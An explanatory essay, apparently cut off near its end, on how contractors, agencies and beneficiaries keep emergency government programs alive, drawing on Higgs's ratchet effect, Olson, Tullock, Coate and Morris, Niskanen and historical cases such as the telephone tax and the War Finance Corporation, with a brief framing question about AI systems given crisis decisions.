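# How contractors and agencies keep emergency programs alive, and whether the same would happen with AI

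## What is a crisis-era program, and who gains a stake in it?

Governments respond to wars, depressions and epidemics with new taxes, agencies and legal powers, and some of these remain long after the emergency ends. Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to the behavior of voters, officials and firms in politics, attributes this partly to people who come to depend on these measures and work to keep them. This explanation may also apply to artificial intelligence. If a government hands decisions to AI systems in a crisis, the firms that sell those systems and the agencies that use them may prefer that the systems keep making those decisions afterward.

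The United States telephone tax is a familiar example, though Congress repealed and revived it several times before it lasted. *Waste of the Day* (RealClearInvestigations, 2025) repeats the usual, mistaken account, in which Congress created the tax to pay for the Spanish-American War of 1898 and kept charging it for more than a century, at a total cost to callers of $128.6 billion. *The Federal Excise Tax on Telephone Service* (Talley, 2005), written for the Congressional Research Service, traces the interruptions. In 1898 Congress imposed a tax of one cent on calls costing more than 15 cents, and in 1902 it repealed the tax. It revived the tax in 1914, declined to extend it in 1916, imposed it again in 1917 and repealed it in 1924. The lasting tax dates from 1932, when the Depression had cut income tax receipts. Congress raised the rates during the Second World War, promising that the increases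 would end six months after the fighting did, but in 1947 it continued them indefinitely. A 1965 law scheduled the whole tax to end in 1969. Congress postponed that date because of spending on Vietnam and later because of deficits, and in 1990 it made the tax permanent at 3 percent.

Telephone companies opposed the federal telephone excise tax. USTA's *The Federal Telephone Excise Tax*, written around the turn of the century, set out the trade association's plan to press for repeal alongside AT&T, Bell Atlantic and the cellular industry. Congress then passed a measure that included repeal, but President Clinton vetoed it (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The tax survived mostly because the government wanted the revenue, so survival alone is not enough to infer that a lobby was behind it.

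A crisis-era program is a spending program, legal power or service that a government starts or greatly enlarges and presents as a response to an emergency. The definition depends on how the government presents the program because a good deal of what governments adopt in a crisis had been sought before it began. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), Robert Higgs, the economic historian whose work underlies much of this literature, describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long sought, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as mostly a collection of subsidy schemes that farm lobbies had long sought.

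A program's constituency consists of the people and organizations that gain from it and would lose if it ended, whether or not they defend it. A constituency can exist before its program, as the farm lobbies did. Rollback means ending the program or giving the authority it conferred back to whoever held it before.

### What each party would lose

The supplier, the firm that does the work, would lose revenue if the program ended. It might also lose the use of plant and staff that it acquired for a single customer. Its employees would lose jobs.

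Agency staff would lose budgets, posts and powers if an emergency program ended. Higgs gives the example of the American military in 1945. Military spending had passed 40 percent of GDP at the peak of the war, and returning to the 1940 level would have cut it to about 1 percent. Hundreds of generals and admirals, many of them recently promoted, faced involuntary retirement. Higgs acknowledges that some managers of emergency programs are keen to go back to normal.

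Beneficiaries receive the payment, protection or service that the program exists to provide. If the program ended, they would lose income or security they had planned around, as would a farmer who had planted crops expecting a supported price. A beneficiary may be a company, but its interest differs from a supplier's. The farmer wants the price support and has little reason to care which office administers it, while a contractor wants the contract and may not care what it is for.

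If a crisis-era program ended, legislators would lose votes among the people who had benefited from it. Members of the committee that oversees the program would also lose some influence, and if the program were a tax, they would lose revenue to spend on other things.

An iron triangle is a stable alliance of a legislative committee, an agency and the private groups that profit from the agency's program. Higgs argues that a crisis creates new triangles and strengthens old ones, and that their leaders will look for reasons to limit or avoid cutbacks. They have an advantage because each of them has much at stake, while the cost to any one taxpayer is small.

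### Spending, authority and function

Whether a program has survived depends on whether one looks at its funding, its legal authority, or its function. The function is the work itself, whether or not the original supplier still does it. One of these can end while another continues, and this happens more often than one would expect from the word "program".

Government authority can outlast the spending that came with it or grow years before spending does, so budgets alone can miss it. The Supreme Court upheld rent controls and military conscription during the First World War, and Higgs notes that those rulings still carry legal weight, long after the wartime army demobilized. According to an encyclopedia entry at Econlib, an online economics library, the Social Security Act enlarged the power and scope of the federal government in 1935, but the system had no major effect on federal spending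 until two decades later.

A function can outlast the organization that first performed it. The Supreme Court overturned the Agricultural Adjustment Act in 1936, and the government later eliminated the agency that administered it. By then Congress had begun passing new statutes, and the Department of Agriculture has administered farm price and income supports under them ever since. Someone counting agencies would record a rollback that farmers would not have noticed.

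A program can likewise continue after a private firm loses its contract. A government that changes vaccine manufacturers is still buying vaccines, so the old manufacturer's loss doesn't show whether the state has withdrawn. The distinction between firm and program matters more when the firm holds delegated authority, meaning power that an official or legislature has given to an agency, a contractor or an AI system to make or carry out decisions. Cancelling the contract removes the firm, but the next supplier inherits that authority unless an official takes it back.

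Some crisis measures that survive are harder to reverse than others. Higgs ranks what people can win in a crisis from least to most potent: new personnel, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. A successor can replace an appointee, but a policy that has run for some years has people who depend on it. A statute is harder to repeal than to pass because legislative procedure favors whoever defends the existing law, and a Supreme Court precedent may stand for generations. The ranking is Higgs's judgment rather than the result of a count, but it suggests that budget cuts are weak evidence of rollback when the statute remains in force.

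### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known account of why governments do not shrink all the way back is Higgs's ratchet effect. It has five phases.

In normal times almost every large proposal has organized opponents, and most proposals stall. Expansion begins when a crisis frightens the public into demanding that the government "do something". Few people have a particular measure in mind, so officials have wide discretion, and interest groups stop opposing one another's plans in exchange for getting their own. Once the emergency programs are running, they enter a stage of maturity, in which their managers defend them against critics, enlarge their budgets and become established, while everyone else gets used to them. Retrenchment comes when the danger fades and the public tires of the burdens. The programs' defenders then come under pressure and give up part of what they gained, but not all of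 it. In the new normality that follows, government grows from a higher base.

Higgs compares the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one, rather than with its size beforehand, because he assumes that government was growing anyway. Suppose a hypothetical government of size 100 grows by 2 percent a year, so that it would reach about 122 after ten years without a crisis. If a crisis pushes it up to 180 and retrenchment brings it down to 130 by the tenth year, there is a ratchet of about 8. If retrenchment brings it down to 115, there is no ratchet, even though government is bigger than before the crisis. The gap also has to last, so a crisis does not produce a ratchet if later growth slows until government returns to the path it would have followed anyway.

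This is a demanding standard, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. "Size" here means what Higgs calls the true size of government, a composite of its size, scope and power, and the curve in his primer is a schematic that isn't based on data. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he argues that the institutional and ideological legacies of an emergency matter more than the fiscal ones, and that no econometrician can isolate them in a time series.

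Organized interests are only part of this explanation. Higgs says that opportunists' actions create the ratchet, but that it also requires an "essential condition", a public already disposed to see government as the rescuer of first resort. His reason, given in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), is that crises ratcheted government upward in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth, which also had emergencies. Nineteenth-century wars had contractors too, so people with something to lose cannot be the full explanation. The telephone tax loosely fits the pattern, since Congress twice repealed it within about six years of a war's end but kept it after 1932, though chronic deficits would also explain why it kept the tax.

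Higgs is a libertarian, and his choice of words reflects it. He calls the people who win programs in a crisis "opportunists", and he ends his primer by warning that the government's response is often more dangerous than the threat. His politics don't make the five phases wrong, but they do affect what he counts as a problem, since a program that lasts because it works would look the same on his curve as one that lasts because a lobby protects it. His examples are also mostly programs that survived, so they don't show how many emergency programs ended.

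In 2025 *The Independent Review*, a journal Higgs edited for many years, published a symposium on the model. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces its four papers. The one most relevant to constituencies is by Mikayla Novak, who treats interests and ideas as parts of a single activity. She argues that people who want to keep the rents of a crisis (income above what a firm or person would need to stay in that line of work) blend self-interest with moral argument. On this view, a contractor who says the nation must never again be unprepared may believe it, and the belief helps the contractor keep the contract. Sincerity is therefore poor evidence against self-interest, and vice versa.

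Two of the other papers deal with crises that feed one another. In *The Nuclear Ratchet*, Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall trace the American nuclear arsenal to "compounded" crises, first Nazi Germany and then a nuclear Soviet Union. The second emergency arrived before the government had finished cutting back after the first. They also argue that ideology helps explain why the United States did not use the weapons again after 1945 and why it began to reduce its stockpile in the mid-1960s. Public belief can therefore restrain a program that has powerful defenders. Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm describe a ratchet between the United States and China, in which each government's expansion is a crisis for the other. In the remaining paper, Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March study Operation Warp Speed, the American partnership of six vaccine developers and seven sub-agencies, and argue that the working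 relationships outlived the Covid-19 emergency. All four papers extend the model, but by Hall and Yonk's account none sets out to test whether it fails.

### Lasting interest or lasting need?

A serious objection is that programs may last because the need for them lasts or because the public wants them, and that a crisis may only have brought forward programs that were coming anyway.

Higgs grants that an arms race and costlier weapons raised the real demand for defense after 1945, but replies that most federal spending has nothing to do with defense. He also doubts that voters direct policy in any detail, since few of them know what the policies are. This second reply is weaker, because a voter can want a pension without knowing any clause of the Social Security Act. Higgs does not really deny that the public came to want more government, since he cites survey evidence that American attitudes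 toward laissez-faire reversed almost completely over fifty to seventy-five years. The disagreement is over whether crises led people to want it.

Some evidence suggests that government grows for reasons other than crises. Hall and Yonk report that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, while state employment rose from 1.1 million in 1955 to 5.4 million and local employment from 3.5 million to nearly 15 million. Employment grew fastest at the levels of government that do not fight wars, although headcounts leave out contractors and are a poor measure of authority. Participants in an online debate hosted by Econlib (2014) tested the crisis explanation against Sweden, which built a large state without fighting in either world war. A defender of Higgs replied that the crises still affected Sweden, and that its figures show government shrinking only partway after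 1945. Another participant noted that the American income tax amendment came just before the First World War. The debate did not settle the question, partly because almost no country avoided the upheavals of those decades.

Individual programs are easier to judge than whole governments. If need sustains a program, its budget should roughly follow some measure of the original problem, such as infections or unemployment, and a budget that holds steady while the problem recedes needs another explanation. Denkyirah and March make a similar argument about Covid-19 vaccines, where federal funding continued after public use had fallen sharply. This is suggestive at best, because the disease had not gone away. Comparing programs whose original problems have faded equally would tell us more, because we could see whether those with well-organized suppliers last longer. Opinion polls help if they predate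 the program, but much less if they come later, when people have had years to grow used to it. When a government can no longer have both the function and the supplier, it probably needed the work if it puts it out to tender and lets the old firm go, but need is a much less likely explanation if it keeps the firm and finds it something else to do.

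## Why can a small group keep a program that the wider public pays for?

Most voters would rather stop paying for an emergency program once the emergency ends, and they greatly outnumber the people who profit from it. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why the smaller group can still win. These are easier to compare using a single invented case.

Suppose that during an epidemic a government signs contracts for protective equipment worth $1 billion a year. One supplier has half of the contracts, and two others have a quarter each. A tenth of what they receive is rent, so together they earn $100 million a year more than it would take to keep them in the business. One hundred million households each pay $10 a year for the program. The epidemic has since ended, and the equipment now goes to a warehouse and will never be needed. Few real programs are this useless,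 but the assumption rules out lasting need as the reason the program survives.

### Who finds a campaign worth paying for?

Each side wants what economists call a collective good, a benefit that reaches everyone in a group once anyone has obtained it. All three suppliers gain if the legislature renews the program, including any that did not lobby, and every household saves $10 if the program ends, whether or not it did anything to end it.

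The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), worked out when one member of such a group would pay for the good alone. The condition is

F_i > C / V_g

where V_g is what the whole group gains, F_i is the fraction of that gain that goes to member i, and C is the cost of obtaining the good. Multiplying both sides by V_g gives V_i > C, so the member's own gain has to exceed the entire cost.

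Suppose a campaign to renew the program costs $30 million a year and the suppliers stand to keep $100 million, so C / V_g is 0.3. The large supplier's fraction is 0.5, which is above 0.3, so it would spend $30 million to keep $50 million even if the other two gave nothing. They have good reason to give nothing, because they benefit from the campaign either way. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

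The households could mount an equally expensive campaign to end the program. Together they would gain $1 billion, about 33 times the campaign's cost, whereas the suppliers gain only about three times what they spend. But each of the 100 million households would gain only $10, so none would spend $30 million on a campaign alone. Splitting the bill would cost each household only 30 cents, but a household has little reason to pay. If the campaign succeeded, the household would get its $10 whether or not it had contributed, and one missing 30-cent contribution would not make the campaign fail.

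In Olson's terms, the suppliers are a "privileged" group because at least one member would pay the whole cost alone. The households are a "latent" group because no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. If the suppliers' campaign cost $60 million, even the large supplier would not pay for it alone. The suppliers would then be an "intermediate" group, whose members have to reach some agreement but are few enough to notice who isn't contributing. Olson's theory does not predict whether an intermediate group will succeed.

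Even a privileged group lobbies less than would be best for its members as a whole. The large supplier gets half of what each extra dollar of lobbying brings in, so it stops when an extra dollar returns $2 to the three suppliers together. If the three acted as one firm, they would continue until the return fell to $1. Olson's small groups are therefore not especially efficient, but they only have to lobby more effectively than a hundred million households that do nothing.

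The three suppliers might compete hard for contracts and still pay for the same lobbyist to defend the program. Olson observes that firms want fewer rivals in a market, because one firm's sale is another's loss, but welcome more members in a lobby, because a new member shares the cost without reducing what the others gain.

Employees and beneficiaries are usually too numerous to organize in this way. Olson argues that a large group acts only if something rewards those who join or punishes those who don't. His best example is the American Medical Association, which helped doctors with malpractice suits and published a journal that most of them read. Doctors joined for these services, and the association gained political power as a by-product. A trade union or other organization that already exists for another reason can therefore defend a program its members would never have organized to defend.

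Olson relies mainly on counts of organizations and their members. In a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The figures support his claim that small industries organize readily, but they don't show how often those industries got what they wanted. Olson himself warns against inferring that business generally wins. An industry has unusual power over questions that matter mainly to itself, but business as a whole is another large, poorly organized group. If he is right, our three suppliers should find it easier to defeat a bill that ends their program than a cap on all government spending. Thousands of other firms would share the cost of the cap, and each would leave the lobbying to the rest.

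### Why is ending a program harder than never starting it?

Olson's condition does not distinguish between starting a program and keeping one. If the suppliers can persuade a legislature to keep the program, they should have been able to persuade it to start one before the epidemic, and the emergency would not help explain why the program exists. The economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris call the usual interest-group explanation "seriously incomplete" for this reason in *Policy Persistence* (working paper 1995, published version 1999). Having the program must somehow change what people will do to keep it.

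One such change is that people pay for the right to the program's income. In "The Transitional Gains Trap" (1975), Gordon Tullock used taxi medallions as his main case. A city limits the number of taxis, fares rise, and the first license holders make a large gain. When they sell, the price includes all the extra income that buyers expect from the license. In *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (2019), Holcombe summarizes Tullock's argument that later owners earn only a normal return on what they paid, although the inefficient policy remains.

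The same could happen to our suppliers. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the right to $100 million a year forever is worth $1 billion. Suppose the founders sell their firms for $1 billion more than the plants would sell for without the program. The new owners earn 10 percent on that money, which they might have earned elsewhere, so they aren't getting rich from the program. If the program ended, the new owners would lose the $1 billion and the founders would keep their gain.

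Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that New York could not deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned medallions. He thought the harm from such licensing was irreversible. Dublin had partly solved the problem by giving new licenses to established operators, who could recover some of their loss by selling them to newcomers. But New York's medallions did not stay valuable. According to Living Economics, an educational site, the arrival of Uber and similar firms in major American cities brought the medallion market close to collapse, and lenders foreclosed on many loans. The prospect of such losses did not protect owners once passengers could go elsewhere. A contractor whose only customer is the government is safer from this kind of competition, because rivals can't take the program's income without the government's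 consent.

In a comment on Econlib's biography of Tullock, a reader asked why the new owner of an asset would fight harder than the old one, when both would lose the same amount if the privilege ended. The objection is correct about the money, but a sale changes who would be hurt. Legislators who would gladly take a windfall from a profiteer may hesitate to ruin a pension fund that bought the shares at full price, or the bank that lent against them. Coate and Morris also read Tullock as relying partly on people's tendency to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain.

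Tullock saw little hope of undoing existing traps, and his closing advice, quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock*, was to avoid creating new ones. McKenzie (2017) argues that the trap makes reform very hard but not impossible. He adds that politicians can weaken the program's defense by taking some of the rent for themselves, for example as campaign funds. If legislators took $40 million a year from our suppliers in return for renewing the program, the suppliers would have only $60 million a year left to defend.

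The size of the trap also depends on how long buyers expect the income to last. If everyone believed that the contracts would end in three years, the right to the rent would sell for about $249 million rather than $1 billion. A sunset clause, which ends a program on a set date unless the legislature renews it, therefore makes the trap smaller if buyers believe the program will end. Tullock's argument applies less strongly to emergency contracts that come up for renewal each year than to taxi medallions.

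### How does investment make a program harder to end?

Coate and Morris offer a mechanism in which nobody has to sell anything. Their model has two periods and one firm, so this example treats the three suppliers as a single firm. Before the epidemic the suppliers made sportswear. Converting their plants to make protective equipment costs $40 million, and converting them back costs another $40 million. The suppliers earn $100 million a year more by producing for the program than by making sportswear.

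The politician in the model cares about both the country's total wealth and personal gain, and will sacrifice up to a certain amount of public wealth, say $10, for each dollar of contributions.

1. Before any program exists, the suppliers would pay at most $60 million for a year of it, which is the $100 million of extra profit less the cost of converting.
2. The program would reduce the country's wealth by $940 million. Households would pay $1 billion, the suppliers would gain $100 million, and the conversion would use up $40 million. At $10 of public loss per dollar, the politician would want $94 million. The suppliers won't pay that much, so there is no program.
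3. An epidemic arrives and the government starts the program for reasons unconnected with lobbying. The suppliers convert their plants.
4. The epidemic ends. Losing the program would now cost the suppliers $100 million in profit plus $40 million to convert back, so they would pay up to $140 million to keep it. Their willingness to pay has risen by $80 million, twice the cost of conversion.
5. Keeping the program does less damage than starting it would have done, because it saves the cost of converting back. The loss is $860 million, and the politician wants only $86 million. The suppliers pay, and the program continues.

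The only difference from before the epidemic is that the plants now make protective equipment. The suppliers are no better organized, and the politician is no more corrupt. Coate and Morris prove more generally that, within a range of values, the government has the policy in the second period if and only if it had the policy in the first. If conversion costs nothing, the range disappears and past policy has no effect on present policy.

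The model therefore predicts that programs will last longer where suppliers have made larger investments that are of little use elsewhere. It also implies that a program the country needs may never start. Suppose the equipment costs households $1 billion a year and is worth $1.5 billion to them in the year of the epidemic and nothing afterwards. A one-year program would leave them $500 million better off, but a two-year program would leave them $500 million worse off. A slightly more public-spirited politician who foresees that the program will last may refuse to start it, so lobbying after one emergency can lead to deaths in the next.

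The same mechanism can also keep a policy from returning once it is suspended. Coate and Morris apply it to World Bank loans that require a government to drop a policy temporarily. If the firm leaves the subsidized activity during the loan, it no longer has enough reason to pay for the policy's return. In our example, a gap in the contracts long enough for the suppliers to go back to sportswear could end the program for good, but a gap of a few weeks would probably have no effect.

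Coate and Morris state the conditions their result requires. If several firms lobby separately, each may leave the cost of lobbying to the others, and the program may lapse despite the investment. Voters must not respond to the program by electing someone less willing to sell favors. Most importantly, only the firm can lobby. Coate and Morris say the theory "critically depends" on this assumption, and they justify it with Olson's argument that the cost per citizen is too small to be worth organizing over.

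### What if nobody knows who would gain from ending it?

The argument so far has assumed that every party knows what it would lose. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) finds that when people don't know whether they would gain or lose from a change, a majority can reject it even though a majority would gain. The paper's numerical example fits the invented program with few changes.

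Suppose 100 voters in the district with the plants decide whether their representative should support ending the program. Forty work for other local businesses, which would find it easier to hire if the program ended, and each of these voters would gain $2,000. The other 60 work for the suppliers. Twenty of them would move to better jobs and gain $2,000 each, while 40 would lose $2,000 each. Ending the program would therefore help 60 voters and hurt 40.

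The 60 plant workers know these totals, but none of them knows which group they will be in. If the program ends, each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $2,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing $2,000. That is an expected loss of about $667, so voting to keep the program is rational even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. All 60 vote to keep it, and it survives by 60 votes to 40. If the program had ended anyway and people could see how they had fared, the district would have voted 60 to 40 against bringing it back.

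Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. In a second example, 10 voters are sure to gain $3,000 from a reform. Among the other 90, 20 will gain $3,000 and 70 will lose about $670, but none of them knows which group they will be in, so each expects to gain roughly $150. All 100 vote for the reform, and afterwards 70 regret it. Uncertainty still favors existing policy, because the losers can reverse a reform once they learn who they are. When voters reject a reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so the next vote comes out the same way.

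Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade liberalization in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed it against the wishes of business, and business later became its firmest defender. This fits their model, but it also fits Coate and Morris's, since firms will have invested in exporting once the reform was in place. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article of the same name, makes a similar point using their trade model. People move into the activities that gain from a reform and then vote to sustain it, even if they would have rejected it if they had known everything at the start.

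The argument applies better to workers and towns than to the suppliers, who know they would lose. It also requires that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. If the 60 winners compensated the 40 losers, they would still have $40,000 left. Fernandez and Rodrik doubt that the losers would believe a promise of compensation, because the winning majority could stop paying once the program ended.

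### Does the agency want the money or the work?

An agency can defend a program from inside the government, with information that no supplier has. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, gave the standard account of officials' motives in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that an official's salary, reputation, power and patronage tend to rise with the agency's budget, so officials try to make that budget as large as possible.

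An agency that runs a program has an advantage over the legislature that funds it, because the agency knows what the work costs and the legislature doesn't. Suppose a legislature values the first inspection of a warehouse at $180, the next at $179 and so on, and each inspection costs $100. It would want about 80 inspections, because after that each is worth less than it costs. But the agency offers only a package of 160 inspections for $16,000. The package is worth just over $16,000 to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse, and it gets twice as many inspections as it would have chosen. The doubling depends on the value falling by the same amount with each inspection and on the legislature being unable to ask for a smaller package. Legislatures with auditors and competing agencies can often ask for one. After an emergency, though, the agency that ran the program may be the only body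 that knows how much of it the government could safely cut.

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy rejected the assumption that officials seek bigger budgets. He argued that senior officials gain little personally from a bigger budget and do most of the work of fighting for one. They care more about what their jobs involve, and would rather advise ministers and set policy in small, prestigious units than handle routine management. Dunleavy called their efforts to arrange this "bureau-shaping", and contracting out is one method.

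He also separated the money an agency spends on its own staff and premises, which he called the core budget, from the money that passes through it. Suppose the office that runs our equipment program has a core budget of $50 million and pays suppliers another $1 billion. Niskanen's officials would want to defend the program at its full size. Dunleavy's officials would lose much less from a cut to the $1 billion, especially if they could move to more interesting work. The two accounts lead to different expectations about several proposals.

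| Proposal | Niskanen's officials | Dunleavy's senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Contract out the agency's routine work and keep the total budget | Little objection | Welcome it, though junior staff would resist |
| Contract out the work and return the savings to the treasury | Resist | May still welcome it |
| End the supply contracts but keep the policy staff | Resist strongly | Resist weakly |
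| Keep the budget but give the decisions to another ministry | Little objection | Resist strongly |

The last row matters most for delegated authority. If a government tries to take back a power but leaves the budget alone, officials who care about money may resist little, while those who value making the decisions may resist a great deal. Niskanen narrowed the disagreement in 1991 by accepting that officials maximize the part of the budget they can spend at their own discretion, rather than the total. They have little discretion over money already committed to a supplier.

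If Dunleavy is right, contracting out reduces the number of public employees who would lose their jobs if the program ended, but it also creates suppliers who would lose their income, an effect reformers may not intend. It may also leave the agency unable to do the work itself. Senior officials who don't much care for the program could then defend it because their remaining staff could not replace the supplier.

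### Why do some programs never find defenders?

Everyone with a stake in the invented program knows they have one and has the means to act, but a real new program may have to create its own constituency. The political scientist Paul Pierson explains how this happens in "When Effect Becomes Cause" (1993). The essay did much to establish the study of policy feedback, the way an existing policy changes who organizes and what they want.

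Pierson distinguished between the resources a policy provides and its effect on how people understand their interests. A program can give a group money and access to officials, and it can encourage people to make commitments that are hard to undo, such as buying a house near a plant. It can also make people aware that they belong to a group. Veterans of the American Civil War illustrate both effects. Their main organization, the Grand Army of the Republic, reached its greatest size around 1890, after Congress had made pensions much more generous in 1879, so the pensions did not simply reward a lobby that was already at full strength. Coate and Morris similarly suggest in a footnote that a new policy may show its beneficiaries who else benefits, making it easier for them to organize.

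Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer argued in "The Struggle to Remake Politics" (2013) that policies often fail to have this effect. Some provide benefits that are too small or too hard for recipients to notice. Others lack an agency able to run them well, or compete with institutions that work against them. Opponents may also regain power before a policy has had time to win support.

Emergency programs seem especially exposed to these problems. An agency in a hurry may borrow staff from other departments and rent equipment, then return both when the crisis ends. It may send a single payment to millions of people, who then have nothing more to lose if the program ends. If our government had bought the equipment once from existing stocks, the suppliers would have made their profit and had no further stake in the program. Spending the same $1 billion on a new plant with a ten-year contract would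 have given the plant's owner, its workers and the local mayor reasons to want the contract extended.

### Wouldn't the people who pay fight back?

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised the strongest theoretical objection to the accounts above in "A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence" (1983). In his model both sides lobby, whereas those accounts mostly describe lobbying by one. One group pays taxes that must cover the other's subsidies, and each group decides how much to spend on political pressure based on what the other does.

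Taxpayers lose more than recipients gain, because taxes and subsidies lead people to change their behavior in wasteful ways. Economists call the difference deadweight loss. When it grows, taxpayers save more for every dollar cut from what recipients get, so they push harder to cut the program. Recipients get less out of each dollar that taxpayers give up, so they push less hard to keep it. Other things being equal, the programs that survive should therefore be the less wasteful ones.

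This argument seems to apply strongly to the invented program, in which households pay $10 for every $1 of rent that reaches the suppliers. If the government instead gave the suppliers $100 million a year in cash to make nothing, households would save $900 million and the suppliers would be no worse off. Becker would expect political competition to push the government toward a cheaper arrangement like this one.

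A wasteful program may survive even when paying the supplier directly would waste less. A supplier can tell the public that the country needs protective equipment, and may believe it, as Novak's account of rent-seeking suggests. It has no comparable argument for a cash gift. The supplier may also doubt that a later legislature would keep paying, which is Fernandez and Rodrik's concern about compensation. The program may be wasteful partly because the waste hides the fact that it is a transfer.

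Becker argues that, for groups with a given ability to organize, more waste means a smaller subsidy. He does not claim that wasteful programs disappear. He accepts that some groups control free riding better than others, and he expects successful groups to be small relative to the number of people who pay for their subsidies. The payers in our example each pay only $10 per household, so they are still unlikely to organize. Coate and Morris agree with Becker about the effect of organizing, and acknowledge in a footnote that organized citizens would prevent any policy in their model that lowers total wealth.

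The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone with a large enough stake takes the payers' side, even if the households themselves don't. Under a fixed budget, a contractor that wants the $1 billion for a different program has a strong reason to point out that the equipment is useless. The telephone companies that fought the telephone tax were also organized and stood to lose from it. Becker's objection is more convincing for programs that impose heavy costs on a few firms or agencies than for those that cost everyone a few dollars.

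### When should a constituency succeed?

These theories are older than most of the careful attempts to test them. As recently as 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff described his study of close votes as the first systematic evidence on how persistent policy choices are (abstract reposted in Cowen 2023, *Persistence in policy*). If the theories are right, a program whose original need has faded should be more likely to survive when more of these conditions hold. If programs that meet the conditions end as often as programs that don't, constituencies matter less than public choice theorists suppose.

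- **Few suppliers:** At least one supplier would lose more from the program's end than a campaign to save it would cost, or the suppliers are few enough to notice who isn't paying.
- **Sunk investment:** Suppliers, workers or beneficiaries have spent money on plant, skills or homes that would be worth much less without the program.
- **Expected permanence:** Investors and lenders have paid for income that they expect to continue, and they don't believe in any sunset clause.
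- **Hidden winners:** Many people would gain from ending the program but can't tell beforehand that they would be among them.
- **Officials who value the work:** Senior officials would lose decisions or duties that they want to keep, or could not do the work without the supplier. If Niskanen is right, a threat to the budget should be enough by itself.
- **Time and visibility:** The program has run long enough, and its benefits are noticeable enough, for people to see themselves as a group with something to defend.
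- **No organized loser:** No rival contractor, agency or heavily taxed industry would gain enough from the program's end to pay for a campaign against it.

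## What do contractors and agencies do to keep a program after the emergency?

When an emergency ends, a program's defenders first need a reason to continue it. They can argue that a similar danger remains or find the program different work. They then need votes, evidence that the program succeeds, and people who can reach the legislators in charge. Contractors and agencies use the same methods to keep peacetime weapons programs, which provide some of the best-documented examples.

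### A new threat or a new mission

After Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, American military leaders argued that the country needed a much larger force than it had in 1940 because of the Soviet Union. Higgs calls this tactic redefining the threat. He doubts that the Soviet Union endangered the United States itself, though he accepts that it endangered many Europeans and Asians.

The argument did not prevent demobilization. By 1948 military spending had fallen to less than 5 percent of GDP, still well above its prewar level. In April 1950 officials proposed a large buildup in a paper called NSC-68, but President Truman did not approve it until September, after North Korea had invaded the South. The military's warnings may have preserved some of its wartime size, but a second emergency, the Korean War, did far more.

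An agency can also keep its staff and powers and change what it does. For example, Congress created the War Finance Corporation, a federal lender, in April 1918 to help finance war industries, and required it to stop most activities six months after the war. But it went on lending until the end of 1924, according to *Assessing the 1921–1922 federal financial rescue* (Butkiewicz and Solcan, 2025).

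By late 1918 the corporation was preparing to close. Its managing director, Eugene Meyer, proposed that it lend to exporters instead, and Congress agreed in March 1919. Treasury Secretary David Houston suspended the export loans in May 1920, so Meyer resigned and campaigned to restore them. In December Congress passed a resolution to restart the loans. Houston wrote President Wilson's veto message, and Congress overrode the veto in January 1921. Meyer was managing director again by March, according to FEE, a libertarian foundation. That August, after farm prices had fallen by more than half, Congress allowed the corporation to lend to rural banks and farm cooperatives. This authority was due to end in July 1922 but was extended three times.

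The corporation had few wartime clients to defend it, having lent industry only $301.5 million, mostly to railroads. It survived because Meyer believed in temporary government intervention, and because exporters and farmers later needed credit. Meyer left when the lending stopped, although the corporation still existed, which suggests he cared more about the work than the post, as Dunleavy would expect. It also helped that the corporation already existed. President Harding's administration backed it as an alternative to a senator's plan for a new farm credit agency, and the House approved its new powers by 314 votes to 21.

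In 1923 Congress created a system of farm credit banks that made the War Finance Corporation redundant, and its liquidation began in 1925. Eugene Meyer, by then governor of the Federal Reserve Board, helped revive it in 1932 as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Butkiewicz argues in *Eugene Meyer* (2006) that this second agency led to a much larger federal role in finance than Meyer had intended.

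The Emergency Fleet Corporation had an easier change to make, because the government had set it up in April 1917 to acquire and run merchant ships for commerce as well as defense. Its construction program peaked at 3,116 ships in October 1918, but only 378 steel ships had entered service by the end of that month, less than two weeks before the war ended, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Emergency Fleet Corporation*. Higgs notes that the corporation kept building ships and then ran them as a government shipping line. According to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Shipping Board*, its construction arm, which had been the shipbuilders' customer, closed in 1926, but its operating arm lasted until 1936, when the new Maritime Commission took over its functions.

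### Votes and evidence

A contractor that buys parts from firms in other congressional districts gives more members of the House a direct interest in its contract. Rockwell, which developed the B-1 bomber in the 1970s, had suppliers in 48 states. President Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977 anyway, and Congress let his decision stand. Government research money kept the prototypes flying, and in 1981 President Reagan revived the program and ordered 100 aircraft. The suppliers may have helped bring the bomber back, but Reagan had also campaigned for more military spending.

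A program can spread across the country without anyone planning it to win legislators' votes. The War Finance Corporation opened 33 loan offices in 31 states that it chose because they were important for crops and livestock. Those offices would still have given many legislators a reason to support the corporation.

Legislators who want to know whether a program works often have to ask the agency that runs it. The War Finance Corporation's officials reported that their loans had relieved rural banks. They also said, though few outsiders could have checked, that even loans they had approved but never paid out had helped by making other lenders more confident.

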